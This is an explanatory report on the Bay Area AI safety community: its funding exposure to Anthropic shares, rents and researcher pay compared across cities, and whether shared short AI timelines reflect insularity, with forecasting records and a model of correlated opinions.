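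Much of the field's funding has depended on one company's fortunes before. When FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy meant that grants from its charitable arm might have to be repaid. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* includes the argument that this would not happen with Anthropic donations, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. Grantees would then not have to return old grants, but new ones could still stop if the shares lost most of their value.

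Funders can reduce this risk by selling donated shares soon after they receive them and investing the money more widely. Their budgets would then depend much less on Anthropic's success, although their donors might still have friends and former colleagues there. Multi-year grants also help, because a funder can't quickly punish a critical report by refusing to renew them. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, was recently recommended for a three-year grant of $68 million. Outsiders can't check whether the unnamed nonprofit has sold any of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake.

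## Housing, pay and the cost of moving

Much of the money donors give to safety organisations goes on salaries, and a good part of a Bay Area salary goes on rent. The share depends on which side of the bay a researcher lives on. San Francisco is now one of the two most expensive American cities for renters. A one-bedroom apartment in Berkeley, where most of the nonprofits are, rents for about as much as one in Washington and less than one in Boston. Families have a harder time, because larger homes in Berkeley are scarce and expensive.

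### Rents and house prices

Zumper, an apartment listing company, publishes median asking rents for large American cities. *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市* (Wang, 2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, reports Zumper's November figures for San Francisco. The figures for Boston, Washington and Oakland come from Zumper's *National Rent Report* for spring 2026. Berkeley landlords have to register new tenancies with the city, so *Market Medians* (Eberhart, 2026) could use the rents tenants agreed to pay rather than asking rents. The London figure is an average from Trust for London's *Monthly rent by sector* (2026), converted at $1.31 to the pound.

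| Place | One bedroom | Two bedrooms | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $4,410 | $6,620 | Asking rents, November 2026 |
| Boston | $3,000 | $3,600 | Asking rents, spring 2026 |
| Washington | $2,320 | $3,000 | Asking rents, spring 2026 |
| Berkeley | $2,280 | $3,069 | New tenancies, 2025 |
| London | $2,120 | – | Average rent, 2024/25 |
| Oakland | $2,000 | $2,610 | Asking rents, spring 2026 |

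The table slightly overstates San Francisco's lead because its rents are from different dates. In spring, San Francisco's one-bedroom rent was $3,850, still $850 more than Boston's. London is also more expensive for a newcomer than the table suggests. The Office for National Statistics (2026) puts the average London rent in October at £2,350, or about $3,070, for homes of all sizes, but that average includes leases signed years ago.

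Berkeley's figures are less certain. Between October and December 2025, the median rent for new tenancies was much higher than the annual figure, at $2,650 for one bedroom and $4,200 for two, but only 316 of the year's 3,991 new tenancies began in those months. The board is also checking some of its 2025 figures for errors, according to Berkeley Rent Board's *Data & Reports*. Figures from listing sites are mostly close to the annual figure for one bedroom. RentHop's *Average Rent in Berkeley, CA* (2026) gives $2,250, while RentCafe's *Berkeley, CA Rental Market Trends* (2026) gives $2,873, which is still below Boston's figure.

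Most researchers without shares or family money cannot afford to buy a home. The median San Francisco house price recently reached a record $2.15 million (Insurance Journal, *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year*, 2026). A 20% down payment would be $430,000. At the mid-November mortgage rate of 7.11% (Carbonaro, *US rents rise for first time in more than three years*, 2026), a 30-year loan for the rest would cost about $11,600 a month before property tax and insurance. London house prices, by contrast, fell 3.5% in the year to September, and Inner London prices fell 7.2%.

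### How much of this is due to AI?

San Francisco's one-bedroom rents rose 26% in the year to November, while the national median rose 1.7%. Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) found a similar contrast in June, when rents were up 16.9% in the city and 0.8% across California. The causes of San Francisco's increase were mostly local. Carbonaro attributes the national increase to high mortgage rates, which keep people renting, but mortgage rates are just as high in Oakland, where one-bedroom rents had risen only 1.5%, according to Zumper.

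*San Francisco Apartment Vacancy Falls to 20-Year Low* (Berger, 2026) attributes the rise in rents to AI hiring and a lack of new construction. The same number of newcomers would push rents up much less in a city that built homes for them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cautions that it isn't clear how much of the increase comes directly from the AI industry.

Searching for a home now takes a lot of work. An AI engineer and his wife who had moved from Seattle saw about 20 apartments in their first week, including a three-bedroom at $9,000 a month, according to CoStar News' *Bidding wars, scams, frantic renters* (2026). Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026) describes a technology banker who arrived two minutes after a viewing opened and found ten people there.

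The effect of Anthropic's share offering is much harder to see. La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026) reports that the offering created thousands of millionaires whose wealth is already transforming housing markets. But most of the rise in rents came before the shares began trading in late November, and one-bedroom rents slipped 0.5% that month. Many employees can't sell most of their stock until spring 2027. People can still act on money they expect to have, however. Pho's *A $65K job at Anthropic becomes a flashpoint in S.F's affordability crisis* (2026) described a frantic property market in July, when Anthropic's staff were about to become rich. If expectations had already pushed prices up by then, the share sales in spring may add less than landlords hope.

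San Francisco's rent boom has mostly not reached Berkeley. Trulia's *What's the average rent in Berkeley, CA?* (2026) shows a rise of 0.2% in the year to May, while its *What's the average rent in San Francisco, CA?* (2026) shows 26.7% in the year to August. Berkeley's larger homes may be an exception. RentHop's median rent there rose 23% for two bedrooms and 51% for three, to $6,346. Families choosing Berkeley over San Francisco could explain this, but Berkeley had only 252 new three-bedroom tenancies in 2025, so a few expensive listings can move the median a lot.

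### What fellowships, nonprofits and labs pay

Constellation pays Astra fellows $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over the five-month fellowship, and gives each about $15,000 a month for computing. It also helps fellows from abroad with visas.

METR, a safety nonprofit, describes its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs, excluding shares. In 2026 it advertised a post in Berkeley, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, at $286,000 to $503,000 a year. In another advertisement (METR, 2026), it offered $285,548 to $428,581 to an engineer with at least eight years' experience running cloud computing systems. It also covers more than 90% of the premium for a generous health insurance plan.

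In 2024 METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000, and METR's *Technical Recruiter* offered $150,000 to $200,000 for a post outside research. The jobs differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the bottom of the research range has risen by about 80% in two years. Berkeley's rents have barely moved in that time, so the cost of housing can't be the main reason for the increase. Competition with the labs is a much better explanation.

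METR is also one of the best-funded nonprofits in the field, and organisations that rely on small grants can't offer similar pay. Manifund's average grant of about $26,000 would pay a researcher for three months at Astra's rate, and eleven such grants would cover one year of METR's lowest advertised salary. Someone who leaves a fellowship for a tiny new organisation may therefore earn less than half as much as someone who joins METR, while looking for an apartment in the same city.

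The main difference in pay at the frontier labs is that staff also receive shares. Chris Painter, METR's president, has said that METR's salaries are close to the companies' but come without stock. The shares can be worth far more than the salary. A 0.001% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $10 million, which someone at the top of METR's salary range would need 20 years to earn. Early employees are much more likely than recent ones to have a stake of that size, and shares can lose value quickly, as Anthropic's did in the week after its offering.

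Some lab jobs pay little relative to San Francisco rents. The $65,000 job at Anthropic that Pho wrote about pays $5,417 a month before tax, and rent on a typical one-bedroom apartment in the city would take 81% of that.

### A fellow's budget

The table shows what an Astra fellow would have left each month in three kinds of home. The tax is an estimate for a single person earning $8,400 a month all year, and the $2,000 for food, transport, insurance and everything else is an assumption.

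| Monthly | Half of a two-bedroom in Berkeley | One-bedroom in Berkeley | One-bedroom in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $8,400 | $8,400 | $8,400 |
| Income tax | −$1,550 | −$1,550 | −$1,550 |
| Rent | −$1,530 | −$2,280 | −$4,410 |
| Other costs | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Left over | $3,320 | $2,570 | $440 |

A single fellow can live comfortably in Berkeley, even without roommates. The same person could barely afford to live alone in San Francisco, and one dental bill would use up several months' savings. Fellowship stipends are often exempt from payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, but if the contract treats the stipend as ordinary earnings, the fellow would owe roughly another $640 a month.

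California sets a low-income limit for each county to decide who qualifies for subsidised housing. In 2025 the limit for someone living alone was about $110,000 in San Francisco and about $88,000 in Alameda County, which includes Berkeley. A full year at Astra's rate comes to $100,800, so a fellow living alone would count as low-income in San Francisco but not in Berkeley.

The monthly figures exclude upfront costs. A tenant normally pays the first month's rent and a deposit before moving in, which comes to about $4,560 for the Berkeley one-bedroom if the deposit is one month's rent. Someone who can't give up a home elsewhere also pays for two homes at once. The fellow in the one-bedroom would have $1,070 left each month instead of $2,570 if rent or mortgage payments back home were $1,500. The stipend also ends after five months, while most leases run for a year.

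### A family's budget

A mid-career researcher with a partner and two small children needs a bigger home and, if both parents work or look for work, childcare. In the next table, rent is $6,300 a month for a three-bedroom in Berkeley, close to the current figures from RentHop and RentCafe. The monthly figures of $2,500 per child for childcare and $4,500 for other costs are assumptions, and the taxes are again estimates. The partner has no income yet. The higher salary is the lowest METR advertised in 2026, and the lower one, $150,000, represents a nonprofit that pays much less.

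| Monthly | Salary of $286,000 | Salary of $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay before tax | $23,800 | $12,500 |
| Taxes | −$6,500 | −$2,400 |
| Rent | −$6,300 | −$6,300 |
| Childcare | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Other costs | −$4,500 | −$4,500 |
| Left over | $1,500 | −$5,700 |

At METR's lowest salary, the family can cover its costs in Berkeley but saves little. In San Francisco, where a three-bedroom home rents for $9,000 a month, it would be $1,200 a month short. On $150,000, the family can't cover its costs in Berkeley unless the partner earns about $115,000 a year, which after tax would just make up the difference. If the partner looks after the children instead, the family is still $700 a month short.

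Some families would do better than this. The median rent for three-bedroom tenancies that began in 2025 was $4,095, and a family paying that would be $2,200 a month better off. Most of the childcare bill disappears once the children start public school. The budget is tightest for people in their thirties with children under five, who are also likely to have the eight years of experience that METR asked for.

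### Who bears the cost

A researcher who pays rent from a fixed stipend has $300 less each month for other expenses if the rent rises by $300. MATS provides housing for its fellows, so its donors pay for the increase instead.

Whether employers have to raise salaries to cover San Francisco's higher rents depends on how good their employees' alternatives are. Last spring, a one-bedroom in Washington cost $1,530 a month less than one in San Francisco, or $18,360 a year. If 40% of any extra pay goes in tax, a San Francisco employer would have to offer a researcher who could do similar work in Washington about $30,600 more to leave them as well off. For a nonprofit with 30 such employees, that would come to about $918,000 a year, enough to hire three more people at METR's lowest salary. A company can try to recover this from customers or investors, but a nonprofit has to ask its donors, who then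 have less to give to other projects.

A researcher who would live in the Bay Area anyway, to be near friends or a partner, has less bargaining power. The employer can offer less than the full difference in living costs, and the researcher covers the rest.

A one-bedroom in Berkeley costs about the same as one in Washington, so housing costs are almost the same for single people in either city. This matters for METR, which has considered moving to San Francisco. Its staff would then have to pay San Francisco rents or commute, and METR would probably have to compensate them either way.

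Moving can cost a couple more in a partner's lost earnings than in higher rent. If a partner earning $60,000 a year after tax gives up a job to move and takes a year to find another, the lost pay exceeds three years of the rent difference between San Francisco and Washington. No employer's accounts include this loss, so an organisation can easily believe it has covered the cost of a move when it has covered only the extra rent.

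### What the extra rent buys

Some of the extra cost of housing buys a shorter commute. A researcher who works in San Francisco could live in Berkeley and commute for 45 minutes each way, which adds up to 31.5 hours over a month of 21 working days. Renting a one-bedroom in San Francisco instead costs about $2,130 more a month, or $68 for each hour saved. That may be a sensible trade for someone on METR's lowest salary, who earns about $138 an hour before tax, but it would be a poor one for a fellow, whose stipend works out at $48 an hour.

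But much of the extra money employers pay for housing doesn't get their staff, as a group, better homes. If a neighbourhood has 100 apartments and 120 households want one, the 100 that can pay most get them. If every household's employer then adds $500 a month for housing, the same 100 households outbid the same 20, and landlords can charge up to $500 a month more. Nobody has a better home than before, but each employer had a good reason to pay, because its own staff would have lost out if it alone had refused.

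Higher rents should eventually lead developers to build more, so that some of the extra money pays for new homes. San Francisco has built too little for this to help much so far. Some AI start-ups rent luxury apartments for their staff and offer large housing allowances (Paoli, 2025, *AI startups are leasing luxury apartments in San Francisco for staff*). These benefits help the start-ups' employees outbid other renters, including safety researchers, without adding any homes.

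Safety organisations are too small to have the same effect on rents. The whole Bay Area has about 260 technical safety researchers, while Berkeley alone had 3,991 new tenancies in 2025. If every safety nonprofit in Berkeley gave its staff a housing allowance, the staff would keep most of the money rather than lose it to higher rents. Companies that employ tens of thousands of AI engineers can't expect the same result from an allowance.

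### METR's shortage of people

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR wanted to grow to several times its size and could raise the money to do it, but lacked people. METR then had 35 staff and was offering pay of up to $503,000. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 gives an account of the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said that the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally. He would like the whole field to have ten times as many people.

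Barnes has little reason to exaggerate, because a nonprofit's head is unlikely to attract donations by saying that money isn't the problem. Employers can often fill posts by paying more, but METR has already raised its pay a great deal.

The shortage is surely due in part to how few people combine the strong engineering, speed and good research judgement needed to evaluate a frontier model. The labs want the same people and can offer them shares. Painter thinks more lab employees might join METR if governments set up a clear system of regulation, presumably because METR's findings would then carry legal weight.

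Location is probably part of the reason too. METR expects its technical staff to be in the Berkeley office three to five days a week, and for operations posts it expects to consider only people who can relocate and work in person. About 57% of the world's technical safety researchers work for organisations outside the Bay Area, so most people with directly relevant experience would have to move. METR's salaries are high enough to cover rent for nearly all of them, but help much less if a researcher's partner is a doctor in London or their children are halfway through school.

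METR could also hire from other safety organisations, but that would mostly move the shortage elsewhere. Hiring an engineer who has never worked on AI safety helps the field more, but such an engineer has fewer friends in Berkeley and less reason to put up with the move.

### Whom the cost keeps out, and what employers do about it

Young, single, childless people with a few thousand dollars in savings can most easily take a fellowship in Berkeley. They can share a house, leave at short notice and accept that their income may stop after five months. Parents would have to take their children out of school or live apart from them. An applicant's working partner would have to quit, work remotely or stay behind. An applicant without savings may have to borrow the deposit, even though the stipend would easily cover the rent once it arrived.

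Nobody knows how many good researchers the cost of moving excludes, because people who rule out Berkeley at the start never apply. But it must affect who works in the field. Experienced engineers and civil servants are more likely than recent graduates to have families, which makes moving harder, and they know things about running large systems and institutions that graduates don't.

Berkeley's rent control also favours people who arrived long ago. Landlords can charge the market rate when a tenancy begins, but can then raise the rent of a controlled apartment only a little each year. The median one-bedroom tenant who moved in between 1999 and 2005 now pays $1,336, or 41% less than a new tenant. Tenants who moved in between 2016 and 2020 pay almost as much as new ones, so few safety researchers have this advantage. Rent control could still help newcomers who stay, if San Francisco's rent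 increases reach Berkeley. But a couple who need a larger apartment after having a child would have to give up their controlled rent to move.

Employers can respond in several ways, each suited to different people. MATS covers travel, meals and housing, which works well for ten weeks, but few organisations could house whole families for years. Group houses lower the rent for single people but suit few parents. METR's high pay helps families with one earner most. METR can also usually sponsor technical staff from abroad for a work visa that isn't subject to the annual lottery.

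Letting people work from home part of the week costs an employer very little. Someone who has to be in Berkeley only three days a week could live in Sacramento, about 80 miles away, where Zumper puts the rent for a two-bedroom at $1,800 a month. But a researcher with such a long commute would miss most of the dinners and evening talks that are supposed to be a reason for being in Berkeley.

Organisations can also offer work where people already live, as MATS does in London, or look for a cheaper site, as MIRI once did. An office in another city lets local people take a job without their partners having to change jobs or their children having to change schools, though it saves little on rent if the city is London or Boston. An employer that wants such people to move to Berkeley could offer help with childcare or a partner's job search, which might persuade some of them when a higher salary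 would not.

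## Shared beliefs about AI timelines and the charge of insularity

Someone who expects AI to automate most work within three years has a much stronger reason to move a family to the Bay Area than someone who expects it in thirty. Researchers use "timeline" to mean an estimate of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Short timelines are common among San Francisco's AI insiders, a loose group of lab staff, safety researchers, forecasters and investors. Critics suspect that insiders believe in short timelines mainly because their friends do.

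### The San Francisco consensus

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, named the belief the "San Francisco Consensus." The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) dates the phrase to April 2025. In *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt wrote that most people leading AI development agree that models will keep improving as they get larger, that AI is advancing faster than people expected, and that it will bring humanity unprecedented benefits. He added that many of them expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, in two to five years.

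Many safety researchers accept the first two points but doubt the third, and they disagree about what to do. At the picnic held between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, one guest, Skye Gunasekaran, called safety an engineering problem, while another, Elliot Callender, wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. But Marketplace heard the same urgency from everyone. Gunasekaran was reconsidering her plans for a PhD. Callender had begun crossing the road in front of oncoming cars, because saving ten seconds seemed worth the risk with so little time left.

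The best-known early argument for short timelines is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay he published after leaving OpenAI. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold combined. He argued that this kind of growth had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a good high-school student in four years, and that another four years of it could produce models able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Millions of copies could then do a decade's worth of research on algorithms in a year or less.

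Aschenbrenner also thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the labs, understood what was coming. That may have been true, but believing it makes it easy to dismiss anyone outside that group.

### How the AI 2027 authors changed their minds

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project in Berkeley, turned a similar argument into a month-by-month story. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading lab early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

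The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, though many readers took it as their prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance, were later. "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published," Kokotajlo wrote when the group moved its forecasts later, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The group has since moved them earlier three times, starting with AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

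| When | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | AI that codes without help in the early 2030s, and superintelligence in 2034 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly shorter timelines; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

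The rows aren't strictly comparable because their milestones differ. The authors define a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the November change. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the underlying figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A combined test score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 it had risen by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. AI's help alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (80% of 0.9 is 0.72),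 the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

Both inputs are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.08. The 80% figure is an admitted guess. The AI Futures Project's model had also predicted poorly. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's settings had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. The AI Futures Project posted its revision quickly, warned that it might contain errors, and asked for corrections.

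Other insiders had settled on 2027 before the forecasters did. In October 2026 a few hundred researchers, lab executives, activists, funders and politicians met at Lighthaven for The Curve, an annual conference. One panel opened with a story in which AI agents set the labs' research agenda by the end of 2027. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) writes that most people he spoke to seemed to accept it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre in Washington, suggested that a basic form of superintelligence might be five to ten years away, which counted as a long timeline at the conference.

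Kokotajlo's latest forecast at that point gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. So either the people at the conference had gone beyond the evidence, or some of them knew things about the labs' progress that the forecasters didn't. METR's report a month later fits the second explanation, but people who were only repeating one another would have said the same things in October.

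### Public opinion in the Bay Area

Insiders also live among people who use AI more than other Californians do. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) compares regions of the state using a summer 2025 survey by Carnegie California, a branch of a Washington think tank. More than half of employed Bay Area residents said AI had changed their career or was making them think about how it might affect their prospects. Elsewhere in the state, most said it had made no difference. Bay Area residents were also more likely to use AI at work every day and less likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs.

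Bay Area residents also worried more than other Californians about bias, harmful content, false answers and poor-quality work. Experience with AI explains this pattern better than enthusiasm for the local industry's products does, because people who use a tool every day see more of its faults. Worry about privacy, deepfakes and fraud was mostly similar across regions. Klaus and Baldassare report nothing about superintelligence or timelines, so their results can't show whether San Franciscans outside the AI industry share the insiders' expectations.

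### What the bubble critique claims

A group is insular if outside evidence and criticism rarely reach it, or rarely change its mind when they do. A group can agree without being insular. Astronomers all give the same date for the next eclipse, but they would listen to anyone who found a mistake in the calculation. Experts can also have good reason to discount what outsiders think. A lab employee who has used an unreleased model knows something that a professor in another city doesn't, and is insular only if they ignore the professor's good arguments as well as the bad ones.

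The headline of Oreskovic (2026), in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, calls the local AI scene a "reality distortion field". Put more carefully, the complaint has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Insiders get their evidence from the same few sources and discuss it with the same friends.
2. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.
3. Insiders who doubt short timelines lose status, so they keep quiet or leave.
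4. So insiders are more confident in short timelines than the evidence warrants.

The first premise is largely true. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts because of a report by METR, another Berkeley nonprofit, about a lab across the bay. Its earlier forecasts also relied on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Two of the project's founders began working with Kokotajlo through a fellowship at Constellation.

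In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) see serious problems with that method. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and people disagree strongly about how fast the trend will go. The authors therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up the labs' engineers. Revenue is a fairly independent check because millions of customers have to decide to pay. The speed-up figures rely partly on lab employees' reports of their own productivity, which the authors admit may be too high.

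Sorting can produce agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 200 of the world's 1,000 researchers believe in short timelines, and that 60% of believers move to a hub but only 10% of the others do. The hub would then have 120 believers and 80 doubters, while 80 believers and 720 doubters would remain elsewhere. Belief in short timelines would be 60% in the hub and 10% everywhere else. The hub's majority would be almost no evidence for short timelines, since it would reflect only who moved.

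### How many independent opinions?

The second premise has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that *n* people estimate the same date, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that their errors are identical. If each person's error has a variance (average squared size) of *v*, the variance of the group's average is

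v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For *m* people with unrelated errors it would be *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
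| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent opinions never exceeds 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation between them, no matter how many people join. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 people to 1,000 adds little, so 1,000 people who all expect 2027 are only slightly better evidence than 10 who do.

Ten equally accurate outsiders with independent errors would together be three times as informative as those 100 insiders. But outsiders may know less, and if their typical error were twice as large, each would count for only a quarter as much. All ten would then be worth 2.5 independent insiders, slightly less than the 3.3 that the 100 insiders are worth. The critique therefore depends on outsiders being reasonably well informed as well as independent.

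Nobody has measured how correlated Bay Area forecasters' errors are. Their agreement isn't enough to establish this, because they would also agree if they were all correct. Measuring it would require checking their forecasts on many questions with known answers to see whether they tend to err in the same direction.

### Can scientists talk to each other too much?

Close contact can also make a group settle a question too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist tries whichever method looks better to them, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If the new method is better but happens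 to give poor results early on, everyone may abandon it, and they then get no further results that could show them their mistake.

Zollman compared networks in which everyone sees everyone else's results with rings in which each scientist hears from only two neighbours. The rings took longer to reach agreement but more often settled on the better method. In a ring, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few scientists at first, while the others keep testing.

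Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They reran the model with many settings and found that limiting contact helped only when the problem was hard, meaning few scientists, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. Otherwise the fully connected group was just as accurate and faster.

For example, suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 51%. A scientist who tries the new method 1,000 times has about a 27% chance of seeing 500 successes or fewer, which would make it look no better than the old one. If the new method works 60% of the time, that chance is less than one in a billion. When the difference is that large, sharing the result with everyone can only help.

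Zollman's worry applies more to the choice of research topics than to timelines. The labs release new models every few months regardless of what safety researchers believe, so evidence about the pace of progress keeps arriving. But if safety researchers lose interest in an approach after two disappointing experiments, perhaps nobody will try it again. The field is small, its experiments are noisy, and it is often unclear which of two approaches is better. These are most of the conditions that Rosenstock and colleagues found necessary for the problem to arise. Catalini found that the topics of neighbouring labs in Paris grew more alike over time, which suggests that the danger is real.

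### Does dissent cost status?

The third premise has the least evidence. Oliver Habryka described strong social pressure over whom to admit to Lightcone's office, but it concerned awkward people rather than people with long timelines. Insiders argue openly about regulation, whether companies should publish their models' weights, and whether AI will kill everyone. Toner gave her estimate of five to ten years in a talk at The Curve. Kokotajlo publicly lengthened his timelines in the winter of 2025–26, and his next forecasts drew as much attention as his earlier ones.

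These are all prominent people, though, and a new fellow who hopes for a job might be more careful. Someone who thinks powerful AI is forty years away would also probably not come to The Curve, or might move to other work without ever arguing about timelines. Lab employees face financial pressure too, because they own shares whose value depends partly on investors' expectations of rapid progress. A researcher could test whether fear for their status affects people's stated timelines by asking the same people twice, once by name and once anonymously. If it does, the anonymous answers should give later dates.

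### What other experts expected

Whether insiders are overconfident is an empirical question, but no survey directly compares people in the Bay Area with people elsewhere. The closest substitutes compare AI specialists with general forecasters and the public.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth, which AI achieved in July 2025, is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's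 best school-age mathematicians.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, which makes them weaker evidence, just as agreement among specialists is weaker evidence when their views are correlated. If the four count as one result, the odds are only about 3 to 1, and if they count as two, about 8 to 1.

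Two of the Bay Area's best-known safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, bet on the Olympiad at about the same time. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano's forecast was no better than those of the tournament's specialists. Yudkowsky's was closer, but he still thought the medal unlikely.

Over all 38 questions with known answers, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, so the participants' errors must have partly cancelled out. On the AI questions, however, the participants, who could have corrected errors made in San Francisco, mostly erred in the same direction as one another.

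More recent forecasts show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares predictions, including his own, with results over about 18 months. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
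| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annual revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
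| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were already higher than those of most experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve something like one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. AI appears to have solved one of them, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, 28 years before the researchers' median date. It had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

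Those researchers were experts, and most were not San Francisco insiders, so this is about as close as the evidence comes to a direct test. Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. When he predicted it in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given that progress a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### Where insiders were wrong

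Some insiders expected too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions, of which five had a clear result by September. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. Three others missed their deadlines: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Geoffrey Hinton made the fourth failed prediction, about radiologists, in Toronto. Five predictions are too few for a meaningful success rate, and the site picks the most publicized ones, which are probably less careful than average.

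Todd also found that AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that when a chief executive predicts something within six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. By that rule, a lab leader's forecast of two years could mean two to six years, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether to start a PhD.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred, though the gap has narrowed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90% in August. The scenario was published 33 months before the end of 2027. At 70–90% of its pace, the same events would take 37 to 47 months, ending between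 the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. This calculation assumes a steady pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo no longer expect.

### What is still undecided

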